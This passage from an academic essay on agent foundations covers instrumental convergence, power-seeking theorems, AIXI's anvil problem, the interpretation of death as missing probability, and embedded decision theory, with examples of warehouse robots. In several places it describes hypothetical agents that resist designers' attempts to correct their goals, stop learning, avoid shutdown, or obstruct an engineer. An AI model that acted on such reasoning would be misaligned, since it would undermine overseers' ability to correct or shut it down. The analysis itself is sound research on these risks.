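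The realistic robot would also accept a payment of 12 parcels, because its intelligence is worth 11.16 parcels to it on that day and less on every later day. It would accept even though nothing able to plan a route would be left afterwards. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the agent's observations do not depend on how it has modified itself, and a payment for modification breaks that assumption.

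*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* offers another argument against goal preservation: an agent that abandons its goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. That may be right if instrumental rationality only requires an agent to take the means to whatever goals it has at the time. But a realistic agent must meet a stronger requirement. Before it acts, it scores the whole future by its present utility function, and abandoning the goal is one of the actions it scores. The objection therefore shows that goal preservation depends on how the agent evaluates the future, as Everitt and colleagues also found, and that taking the means to its current goals is not enough to guarantee it.

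Realistic agents may protect parts of themselves that their designers wanted to be able to change. If the designers wrote the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent meant to learn its utility function gradually may modify itself to stop learning, and one meant to explore may modify itself to stop exploring, because it currently estimates that exploration lowers expected utility.

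### How many goals favour survival

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence extends the point from parcels and chess to goals in general. It holds that some means, such as staying in existence, keeping one's goals and acquiring resources, are useful for so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments for the thesis need an account of what it is for something to promote a goal. In the parcel example, an action promotes the goal if it raises the expected number of parcels. Theorists also need an equally definite account of "many goals" to count over all goals.

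In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) study Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite list of states, a finite list of actions, and fixed probabilities for moving from one state to another after each action. A reward function gives every state a number, and "switched off" is a state like any other. To define "most reward functions", they group each reward function into a family with all those made by swapping its rewards between states. A statement holds for most reward functions if, in every family, at least as many members count for it as against it.

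Suppose a machine can end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, parked at the north depot or parked at the south depot. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, and the machine maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so it heads for the state worth 2. Of the six ways to assign the rewards, two make "switched off" the best state and four make one of the depots best. With 99 places to park instead of two, only one assignment in a hundred would make "switched off" the best state.

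One of the theorems implies that, in this kind of case, a policy that maximises average reward does not end up in any particular resting state for most reward functions when others are available. An agent cannot leave a shutdown state, so a policy that does not end up there must avoid entering it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, using its rules of movement but not its usual score. If the player dies by going left and can reach thousands of other long-run patterns by going elsewhere, most reward functions favour not going left, although few of them resemble the real score.

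A second result applies however much the agent discounts the future. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with the states relabelled, then under some further conditions the first action is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe this as a tendency to seek power. They define power as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from a given state. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

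The assumptions are strong. The agent follows an optimal policy, knows exactly which state it is in, and acts in a finite world with suitable symmetries. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to more realistic cases but do not prove it. They also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, though they acknowledge that designers are more likely to write some reward functions than others.

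*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement that the agent act optimally. Its results apply to any decision procedure that can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing a parameter, such as the reward function. This includes every procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that the leading theorems of this kind still face five challenges.

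The most direct challenge to survival as a convergent goal is Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. A desire function gives each possible world a number, much like a utility function over world histories. Gallow asks whether, in a choice between n actions, some action has a better than 1 in n chance of being the one Sia takes. This is a low bar, since with ten actions a probability of 11 per cent would meet it.

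Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her desires unchanged, and towards choices that give her more choices later on. He finds no bias towards survival as such, or towards acquiring resources. The bias towards keeping her desires unchanged has less to do with survival than it appears. In a comment on the essay, Gallow explains that he means Sia would rather not have her desires changed, and dying does not change them.

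He also distinguishes between the claim that a thing would be valuable to have and the claim that it would be rational to pursue, which the literature often conflates. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. The same distinction applies to the delivery robot on its last four days. On the first three of those days, an intact body is still worth something to it, but less than the half parcel it would give up by being more careful.

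Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues less than it seems. Suppose Sia has a hundred plans, one of them fatal, and each has a different outcome. If her desires are random, she is as likely to prefer the fatal plan to any single alternative as the reverse, but it has only a 1 in 100 chance of being her favourite overall. Survival matters here because the other ninety-nine plans require it, which is the bias towards having more choices later. Gallow accepts that this bias can coincide with self-protection in particular decisions, but he denies that the two are the same. They would differ in a decision where dying left as many options open as living.

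Gallow's model also treats how much Sia likes one world as independent of how much she likes any other. The delivery robot's preferences lack this independence, because it ranks all worlds with ten delivered parcels equally, whatever else happens in them. Most goals that people would deliberately give to a machine have some structure of this kind. Random desires represent complete ignorance of what an agent wants, but an engineer who defines the robot's goal by the number of parcels delivered already knows something about what it wants.

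### Survival as a wider set of options

Tarsney studies what can be said about an agent without knowing its goals, and he does not assume that the goals are drawn from one particular distribution. The agent faces a tree of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. Its utility function may come from any probability distribution that meets three conditions: swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely the utility function is, no utility function may be ruled out in advance, and the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes.

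An agent's options at any point are the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about from there. If one choice leaves open every option that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to take the first. If the first choice also lets the agent shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, starting from any of the old distributions, a random agent takes it with probability 1. The agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain those options.

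Survival is one of Tarsney's applications. A dead agent has only one option, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could usually get nearly the same result by doing nothing, and it has other options too. This makes survival a convergent goal without any assumption about what the agent wants, though Tarsney notes that the argument involves some idealisation.

The idealisation fails where other people respond to the agent's death. In the parcel example, the depot replaces a wrecked robot but might leave an idle one in place. The robot can then bring about a future with a working replacement only by being destroyed, so survival no longer keeps open every possibility that death does. The argument also assumes that the agent gives up nothing to survive, but a robot that takes the careful route delivers half a parcel a day less than it could by the shortcut.

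Tarsney proves that his approach cannot rank every pair of choices. Suppose there are four outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 each for the rest. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first choice and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is happy with only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Nobody can say which choice a random agent will probably make without knowing whether agents are more likely to be easy or hard to please.

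He concludes that power, with survival as a special case, is a convergent goal, but that this may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where every gain in power requires giving something up. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. He adds that an agent might strongly dislike seeking power for its own sake. If such preferences are possible, no goal is certain to be convergent. But they need not remove the tendency to seek power, because someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to like it.

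*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's criticism, arguing that the case for power-seeking needs more substantive assumptions about what artificial agents are like, possibly including technical details of how developers build them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that Gallow's doubts about random desires can be avoided. It derives the direction of the incentive, though not its size, from premises about the agent's persistence, without assuming any distribution over goals. Such a derivation applies only where its premises hold. For example, the premise that the goal is better served if the agent keeps running is true of the delivery robot on its first day, but false once a replacement costs nothing.

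*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats the instrumental convergence thesis as conditional. It argues that the safety concern survives the philosophical criticisms, but that they change what researchers have to show by experiment. Its test gives a language model six kinds of task based on the classic drives. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the result is the share of answers that score at least 0.5. This measures what a model writes when asked, which is weaker evidence than behaviour that sacrifices some of the model's progress towards its goal.

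### Goals that leave the body unprotected

Gallow proves that, for any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each. So however many goals count in favour of self-protection, there are always others that count against it, some of them quite ordinary.

One of his examples is an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving its own intelligence or gathering resources would just delay the milk. Its body stops mattering once the milk arrives, as the delivery robot's does once only W(0) remains. The designer doesn't need to program this indifference to survival, because it follows from the goal, just as the earlier caution did.

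A long-running goal can also give the robot a reason not to survive. Suppose the depot's replacement is a faster model that would deliver 3 more parcels than the present robot in the days remaining, even allowing for the changeover. The loss c is then −3 parcels, and the robot does best by arranging its own destruction without waiting for the shortcut to destroy it.

Gallow gives a similar example about goal preservation. Sia's only goal is to press the left-hand of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing it changes her desires so that she only wants to press the right-hand button, and pressing that one changes them back. In this case, the best way for Sia to achieve her original goal is to change it.

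The clearest exception is an agent whose only goal is to die and which can do so at once. Goals that include being switched off are less simple, because whether the agent has reason to protect itself depends on which histories the utility function rewards. If a robot scores 1 when an engineer presses its off switch at midnight and 0 otherwise, it has a strong reason to keep itself and the switch working until then, since it would score 0 if a box crushed it at noon. If it scores 1 for each hour it spends switched off, it has a reason to switch off now and to prevent anyone from restarting it, whether by ruining its own battery or by obstructing the engineer who comes to replace the battery.

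## Formal theories that place the agent inside its world

A goal gives an agent reason to protect its body only if the agent's world model contains that body. Suppose the warehouse robot's model contains the leaning stack, the boxes and the shelf but not the robot's own computer. The robot can still foresee a collapse, but it expects to go on shelving afterwards. It therefore takes the shortcut past the stack, which it would avoid if its model included the computer.

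Several formal theories try to model the agent as part of its world. Some add only the possibility that the agent's observations stop. Others add the agent's behaviour, or its program and the machine that runs it. All of them still draw a line between the agent and the rest of the world, but in different places.

### AIXI and the anvil problem

AIXI, Hutter's idealised learner, is extremely capable and still leaves itself out of its world. At each step it sends an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r(e). It values its position after a history h by looking ahead to a fixed last step:

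V(h) = the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ ξ(e given ha) × (r(e) + V(hae)), summed over all percepts e

After the last step V is 0, and at every earlier step AIXI takes the action that gives the largest sum. The term ξ is the probability AIXI assigns to the next percept, a weighted average of the predictions of all the environments it considers. An environment's starting weight is 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, so an environment that takes 10 bits fewer to describe starts with 1,024 times the weight. Each new percept shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it well.

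The formula maximises over actions again inside V(hae) and at every later step. AIXI therefore plans as if the same calculation will pick its actions until the end, whatever happens. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

Suppose the warehouse robot's computer runs an approximation of AIXI, and an anvil hangs above it. The program can learn that anvils break other computers by watching those computers stop working. But it can predict only percepts when the anvil falls on its own computer, such as a camera image that turns black. It has no hypothesis in which the anvil damages the calculation that chooses its actions. Writers in agent foundations call this the anvil problem. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012),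 Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may behave very riskily if it does not recognise that something outside it could alter its memory or computing device. They add that AIXI cannot predict changes to its own code even in principle, including helpful ones such as an upgrade by its engineers.

The robot could learn part of what it needs to know from minor accidents. If small knocks have reduced its reward, it has evidence that harder knocks will reduce it more. But its program was still running normally after each of those knocks, so the robot would have to extrapolate to predict what happens when it is destroyed.

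A related gap concerns where the agent is. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview published by Filan, the alignment researcher Kosoy explains that AIXI's hypotheses must predict what the agent itself will perceive. The laws of physics describe particles and fields, not the pixels of one camera, so a usable hypothesis also needs a bridge rule that translates physical states into the agent's observations. Physical theories can be short and elegant, but a bridge rule is extremely complicated. The search for a framework without this division between agent and environment is called naturalised induction, which Kosoy credits to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

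Kosoy illustrates the trouble with a towel. Someone throws it over the camera, and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis open to the agent is that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, at which point a constant of nature changes. A physicist would dismiss this at once, but in the agent's terms "all pixels black" is a simple event. If the exception adds 20 bits to the description, the hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and no image received before the towel can count against it. In physical terms, the exception would have to single out one camera from everything else in the universe. If that took 300 bits, the starting weight would fall by a factor of about 10 to the power 90. (The bit counts are only illustrative.)

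Evolution and cosmology raise a different difficulty because they describe events before the agent existed. Kosoy argues that a Cartesian agent cannot reason about such events at all, since it defines everything by its own experience. The same limit applies to events after the agent is gone. For example, a robot whose goal is to have boxes on the shelf at midnight needs to consider the case where it no longer exists by then.

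### Death as missing probability

AIXI has one way to represent an end to its experience, although this feature was introduced for another reason. Some programs produce a few percepts and then run for ever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all of these in advance, so AIXI has to include them among its hypotheses. Its predictions are therefore semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that the probabilities may add up to less than 1. If an environment gives the three possible percepts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the missing probability is 0.1.

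Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no percepts and takes no actions. They prove that a value-maximising agent then behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. The 0 follows from the sum of future rewards having no terms after death, so nobody has to choose it.

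Whether the agent seeks or avoids death depends on the numbers its designer assigns to rewards. Suppose the agent can either die now or live for ten more steps, and its future rewards are not discounted.

| Rewards | Live ten more steps | Die now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a step, death worth 0 | 5 | 0 | Live |
| −0.5 a step, death worth 0 | −5 | 0 | Die |
| −0.5 a step, death worth −1 a step | −5 | −10 | Live |

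Subtracting 1 from every reward turns the first row into the second and reverses the choice, because it takes 10 in total from the long life and nothing from immediate death. This is consistent with the rule that adding the same number to all utilities never changes which option is better, since that rule applies to the utilities of whole outcomes. In the last row, the designer has made death an explicit state in the model and lowered its reward along with the others, and the agent again prefers to live.

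Martin and colleagues prove this reversal for a version of AIXI that knows its environment from the start. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided some other action has nonzero value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. So the agent can protect itself without a separate survival goal, but its caution may come from where the designer set zero on the reward scale and have little to do with anything it could achieve by living.

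Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself without limit. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way, and that it would be difficult to design a relatively safe means of self-destruction.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it cannot learn from its own death, the only event that could correct an underestimate of the danger. Suppose the true environment carries a 10 per cent risk of death at each step, and a safe environment would produce the same percepts in the same proportions. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds it assigns to the dangerous environment over the safe one by 0.9. After 44 steps, the odds have shifted about a hundredfold towards the safe environment,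 although the agent had only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving that long.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the course of action it takes, whatever the true risk. It can still believe that other actions would kill it. An agent that always stays away from a cliff gets no evidence about jumping, so it may keep believing that a jump would be fatal. It becomes convinced that it cannot die only by taking risks and surviving.

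The approach depends on interpreting missing probability as the agent's death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that missing probability and death tend to coincide. A hypothesis may stop making predictions simply because it is defective. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and examine an agent that assumes the worst possible continuation.

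Their "perilous" environment shows how much depends on this choice. The agent has two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2 to the power −t, so always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or 1. For an agent that always takes action 2, this multiplier and the chance of survival both halve at every step. If missing probability means death, that policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...), or 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1.

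If we interpret missing probability as ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step, because that is the lowest reward in this environment. Always taking action 2 is then worth at least 1. The extra rewards the agent receives while the interaction lasts add 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, or 1/3, for a total of 4/3. With the same rewards and probabilities, the agent now takes the action that might end its interaction with the world.

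The two interpretations agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then adds nothing, just as death does. They differ when rewards can be negative. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of −1 a step, so an agent that receives −0.5 a step has reason to avoid it, and the switch to suicidal behaviour disappears. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance does not by itself justify such pessimism.

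Their paper also extends AIXI from rewards to utility functions over histories of any length. On the death interpretation, the designer must assign a utility to every history that ends and every history that continues forever. Even then, some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent scores 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and 0 if it never does. Pressing at step 10 scores 0.9 and pressing at step 100 scores 0.99, so waiting one more step before pressing is always better. This is a problem for the claim that a utility function completely describes an agent, because this function doesn't determine what the agent would do. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the score.

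All of this keeps AIXI's original boundary between agent and environment. Missing probability represents the moment when percepts stop, but not the computer, the anvil, or a blow that changes what the program does without stopping it.

### Agents that predict their own actions

A more ambitious repair lets the agent treat its own actions as events to predict. The paper on embeddedness failures studies the most direct version, joint AIXI, which uses a single distribution to predict the sequence of actions and percepts. AIXI's hypotheses include no world that contains AIXI, so joint AIXI must predict its own actions without a correct hypothesis about where they come from.

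Wyeth and Hutter show that this can spoil even very simple predictions. In their example, each percept is a reward equal to the action just taken, 0 or 1. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the correct percepts approaches zero as the sequence grows. Under ordinary AIXI's model, that probability stays above a fixed positive number.

The result covers the worst case, involving sequences that no program can generate and that joint AIXI might never choose. Missing probability is again part of the problem, because rescaling the predictions at each step to add up to 1 lets the model learn any deterministic environment in its class, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether this also holds for environments that involve chance.

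Another solution is to enlarge the set of hypotheses to include worlds that contain the agent. Reflective AIXI does this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, even when those programs consult the same device. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but consider its main limitation to be that it still assumes unlimited computation, which leaves it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

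*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents a full theory of self-prediction. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The set of universes is rich enough to include the agent's actual universe, of which the agent's own learning is a part. Under that condition, the agent's predictions converge on the truth, even if the world keeps changing because other agents are learning too.

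In such a theory, an agent's knowledge of itself is evidence about the world. Suppose two warehouse robots approach a narrow aisle from opposite ends, and their control program takes 1,000 bits to describe. A universe in which both run that program takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. The prior gives more weight to shorter descriptions, so each robot initially leans towards expecting the other to behave as it does. If it finds itself about to give way, it has some reason to think the other will too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a prior of this type always links beliefs about the agent with beliefs about its environment.

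The boundary returns when the agent has to choose. A universe predicts what the agent will do, and a plan requires predictions about what would follow from each thing it might do. The theory therefore extracts an environment from the universe. It keeps the probability of each percept given the history and the latest action, discards the predictions about the agent's own actions, and puts the policy under evaluation in their place:

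probability of a history under policy π = the product, over all its steps, of π(a given h) × ρ(e given ha)

Here ρ is the agent's weighted average over universes. The agent must give every action a nonzero probability after every history, because ρ(e given ha) would otherwise be undefined for actions it was sure it would not take. The fixed lists of actions and percepts also remain, so somebody has already sorted events into those the agent produces and those it receives.

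The theory's list of requirements for embedded intelligence also leaves out the case the anvil problem is about, in which the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy. A robot built on this theory could predict its own next command and still plan as if a falling box could not change the policy it had chosen.

### An agent that the world computes

Orseau and Ring go much further than self-prediction. Their earlier model, described above with the delusion box, put the agent's code inside the environment but ran it on an indestructible device outside. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* removes the device. The agent starts as a string of bits in the world, and from then on the world computes it with whatever speed and memory are available.

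The value of a starting string comes from a formula with no actions or observations in it:

V(H) = Σ ρ(s given H) × (w × u(Hs) + V(Hs)), summed over all strings s

H is the sequence of strings that have occupied the agent's place so far, s is the next one, and ρ is the probability that the world turns H into Hs. The utility function u scores the sequence, and w sets how much the present step counts. The best agent is the starting string of at most l bits with the highest value. The limit l is the largest number of bits the programmers are willing to write, and it applies only at the start. Afterwards the string may grow, shrink or disappear, depending on the world's laws.

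AIXI's formula takes the largest value over actions at every step, but this one contains no choice after the beginning. Once the string is in place, everything it does is part of what ρ describes. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that set the initial program, such as programmers, exercise genuine choice. They add that the programmers are part of the environment too. (How to define options for an agent inside the world is a question for the next section.)

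Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The designer chooses the starting state of every cell in one square region, and the cells around it may be in any state. Utility is 1 at each step while a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 after that. Small moving patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy the heart. A 10 by 10 square has 2 to the power 100 possible starting patterns, or about 10 to the power 30, and the best is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. The best pattern might have to detect gliders and respond to them in sophisticated ways.

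In this example the utility function directly refers to survival, but Orseau and Ring also mention a utility function that counts the live cells in the whole grid. With that function, the best starting pattern could be one that breaks up immediately, if its debris later fills the grid. Although the theory includes the body and everything that can happen to it, this utility function gives no reason to preserve the body.

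Orseau and Ring point out that the utility function is needed to define which pattern is best, but that the pattern itself may not represent the function in any way. This weakens the claim that the utility function is the agent, because the function could just as well be described as the designer's standard for choosing among patterns. They ask whether an agent's identity lies in its initial program, its utility function or some other part of the computation, and leave the question open.

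When the world can read an agent's code, the agent's behaviour alone no longer determines how well it does. For any given agent, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Such an environment could reward two programs differently even if they gave the same outputs after the same histories. Those two programs count as the same agent under the definition that equates an agent with its policy.

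The only remaining boundary between agent and environment is the limit on which strings the designer may place at the first step. Orseau and Ring expect this boundary to blur or vanish soon afterwards. The later strings in the formula may represent the agent's original location, wherever its pattern has since moved, or the entire world. Without the initial limit, though, the formula would not define a best agent that anyone could build, because the best starting string might be infinitely long.

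The theory is this general because it assumes very little. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring themselves concede that hiding the interaction loop makes it harder to reason about what an agent does, and that they know far too little about ρ, their symbol for the universe we live in. In her interview with Filan, Kosoy says there were problems with Orseau and Ring's solution and the approach never really took off.

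### Finding oneself in a description of the world

Kosoy developed infra-Bayesian physicalism with Alexander Appel. The theory is meant to keep an agent that learns and chooses while removing the subjective point of view from its hypotheses. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set, much like the pessimistic agent that Wyeth and Hutter examine.

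The theory uses sets of distributions because an agent inside the world cannot have an exact hypothesis about everything in it, especially about other agents that are predicting it. Kosoy gives the example of a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a simple rule and the odd-numbered ones fit none of the agent's hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian learner may then fail to learn the rule for the even bits. With a set of distributions, the agent can predict the even bits without making any prediction about the odd ones. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the worst case over the set.

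In the physicalist version, each hypothesis describes the universe from the outside, without mentioning what the agent sees. The agent knows its own source code and searches the described universe for places where that code is running. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there. This search replaces a separate bridge rule for each hypothesis. The agent can more or less ignore a universe in which its code never runs.

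Such a hypothesis can describe the warehouse robot's computer in the same terms as the shelves. If an anvil lands on the computer, the same description covers both the code stopping and the boxes staying where they are. The towel also loses its special status, because a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change depending on one camera would again be very complicated.

Kosoy says that no Cartesian boundary remains anywhere in the agent's world model. There is still a boundary around the program, however, because the agent has to know which code to look for. This boundary does not match the boundary of a body. If two robots run the same code, a search for it finds both, and neither body is more the agent than the other. Kosoy also suggests that modifying an agent can be seen as a special case of destroying it. On that view, an engineer who installs a better route planner ends one agent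 and starts another, even though the robot's body and its goal of shelving boxes stay the same.

The theory scores outcomes with a loss, a number that the agent tries to keep low and that can depend on physical facts and on which computations are running. The loss must be monotonic, which means it can never rise merely because more computations run. The agent may therefore value a computation or be indifferent to it, but it cannot treat the running of that computation as bad in itself. People might reasonably want a machine to prevent a simulation of someone in pain, and this restriction rules out the most direct way of stating that goal. It also affects the robot that scores 1 for each hour it spends switched off, because the robot cannot treat the running of its own program as bad in itself.

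## What counts as the agent's own choice

Suppose a warehouse has a conveyor belt with a lever at each end. The belt lever starts the belt, and the gate lever opens a gate between the belt and the shelf. A robot stands at each lever. Both robots have the same utility function, the number of boxes on the right shelf at midnight, which depends on both levers:

| | Gate shut | Gate open |
|---|---|---|
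| Belt off | 40 | 30 |
| Belt on | 60 | 100 |

The belt is now off and the gate is shut, and each robot expects the other to do nothing. Pulling the belt lever would raise the total from 40 to 60, so the robot there should pull it. Pulling the gate lever would lower the total from 40 to 30, so the robot there should leave it alone. If the robots changed places, the best act for each would change, although their utility functions would stay the same.

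This is the main objection to the claim that a utility function completely describes an agent. The function ranks all four histories but does not determine which of them each robot can bring about. It ranks 100 boxes highest, but neither robot can achieve that alone. The objection does not affect the argument about self-protection, because either robot would still protect its body whenever doing so put more boxes on the shelf.

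### Options as facts about the world

A defender of the utility-only view can reply that the agent's options are facts about the world. A good world model would include which robot stands at which lever, just as it would include the length of the belt. The utility function would then be the only part of the description that belongs to the agent.

A world history contains only what happens. If the gate robot leaves its lever alone, the history includes the shut gate and the 40 boxes, but not the 30 boxes there would have been if the robot had pulled. To work out that number, someone has to decide what to change in the model and what to hold fixed, then recalculate. If they change only the gate robot's act, the possible totals are 40 and 30. If they also change the belt robot's act, 100 becomes possible. If they may change anything the laws of physics allow, every history becomes an option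 for everything in the warehouse, including the boxes.

Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point in *Embedded Agency*. To find an agent that does well in a decision problem, we plug different agents into the problem and compare the results. We can do this only if we have already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, with a slot for the agent, and they consider making that division most of the work.

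The division reintroduced here is thinner than the traditional boundary between agent and environment, and it need not follow the outline of a body. Suppose both robots run the same program on the same readings, so either both pull or neither does. If we treat the program's output as the thing that can vary, the possible totals are 40 and 100, and the gate robot should pull. If we treat only the gate robot's own arm as variable and expect the belt to stay off, it should not pull. *Embedded Agency* raises this problem with two copies of a robot called Emmy. Each copy controls one robot's actions or both, depending on where we draw the boundary around "yourself".

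Adding a list of the agent's options to the utility function might give a complete description, but the list separates what the agent decides from what it doesn't, which is the distinction the utility-only view was supposed to remove. Even Orseau and Ring's theory needs a list of the starting programs a designer may choose.

### An environment that contains the agent

Alexei, the video-game player, can look for the button presses that give the best result. Most theories of optimisation describe this kind of search, in which a function scores a set of possible inputs and the agent looks for the input with the highest score. Emmy, his embedded counterpart, has no such function, only an environment that contains her. Her action is a fact about that environment. Demski and Garrabrant argue that, because she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for her to choose one that is better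 than the others.

The expected utility formula can break down at this point. It uses the probability of each outcome given an action, which is

P(o given A) = P(o and A) / P(A).

If Emmy knows her own program well enough to be certain that she will not take action A, both P(A) and P(o and A) are 0. The formula then requires dividing 0 by 0, so the expected utility of A is undefined.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can get a definite answer and still choose badly, as the five-and-ten problem shows. The agent may take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and its utility is the amount of money it gets. The problem consists of two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The universe program returns 5 if the agent takes 5 and 10 if the agent takes 10. The agent program spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of this form:

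"If the agent takes 5, it gets x, and if the agent takes 10, it gets y."

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. The agent takes 5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes 10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes 5, even though taking 5 is never the better choice.

The explanation uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a suitable proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

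1. Suppose P is provable.
2. A long enough search finds the proof. Since x is 5 and y is 0, the agent takes 5.
3. The universe program returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take 10. In standard logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever follows, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this by the same reasoning.
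6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

The sentence "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is true because the agent does not take 10, and the agent does not take 10 because it has proved that sentence. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent finds the proof by searching longer.

The problem can arise even if the agent doesn't take 10 by default. Suppose the agent instead looks for any proof of what each action leads to, starting with the shortest proofs, and takes the better action. With the simple universe program it takes 10, because it quickly proves that taking 10 gives 10. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If the universe program is more convoluted but has the same outputs, the agent may find a spurious proof before a genuine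 one.

Uncertainty may not solve the five-and-ten problem, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95 per cent. Uncertainty can also give an action a probability above 0 for the wrong reason. Suppose an agent is confident that it will take the left path, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects disaster on the right, because it would be malfunctioning, and so it always goes left. The expected utility of going right is now well defined, but it measures the effects of circuit damage rather than those of taking the path.

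A better remedy, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent take each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns the results from experience. *Embedded Agency* describes a case where this fails. An agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook one random theft but would not hire an agent disposed to steal. If the agent tries stealing at random, it learns the results of random theft, which are a poor guide to the results of stealing on purpose.

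The agent that takes 5 has the right utility function and knows the complete code of both itself and the universe, but it lacks a sound way of treating its own output as something that could vary. Someone outside the program can easily vary that output by replacing it with 10 in the universe program, which then returns 10. This works because the program marks where the agent's output enters. If the universe contained an unlabelled copy of the agent's code, the person making the replacement would first have to find it.

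Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that we lack a good theory of how an agent should work out the results of actions it will not take, not to predict that intelligent machines will leave ten-dollar notes on the table. People seem to manage without such a theory. Someone who knows they will take the ten dollars can imagine taking the five by thinking only about the money. If they also think about themselves, they may decide that they would have to be blind to take the five, and they still choose the ten. Separating oneself from the world is therefore one way to avoid the problem, but nobody has shown that it is the only way.

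### One world, two frames

In *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), the division between agent and environment is a mathematical object that a theorist can write down and move. A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds W has three parts:

- a set A of options for the agent
- a set E of options for the environment
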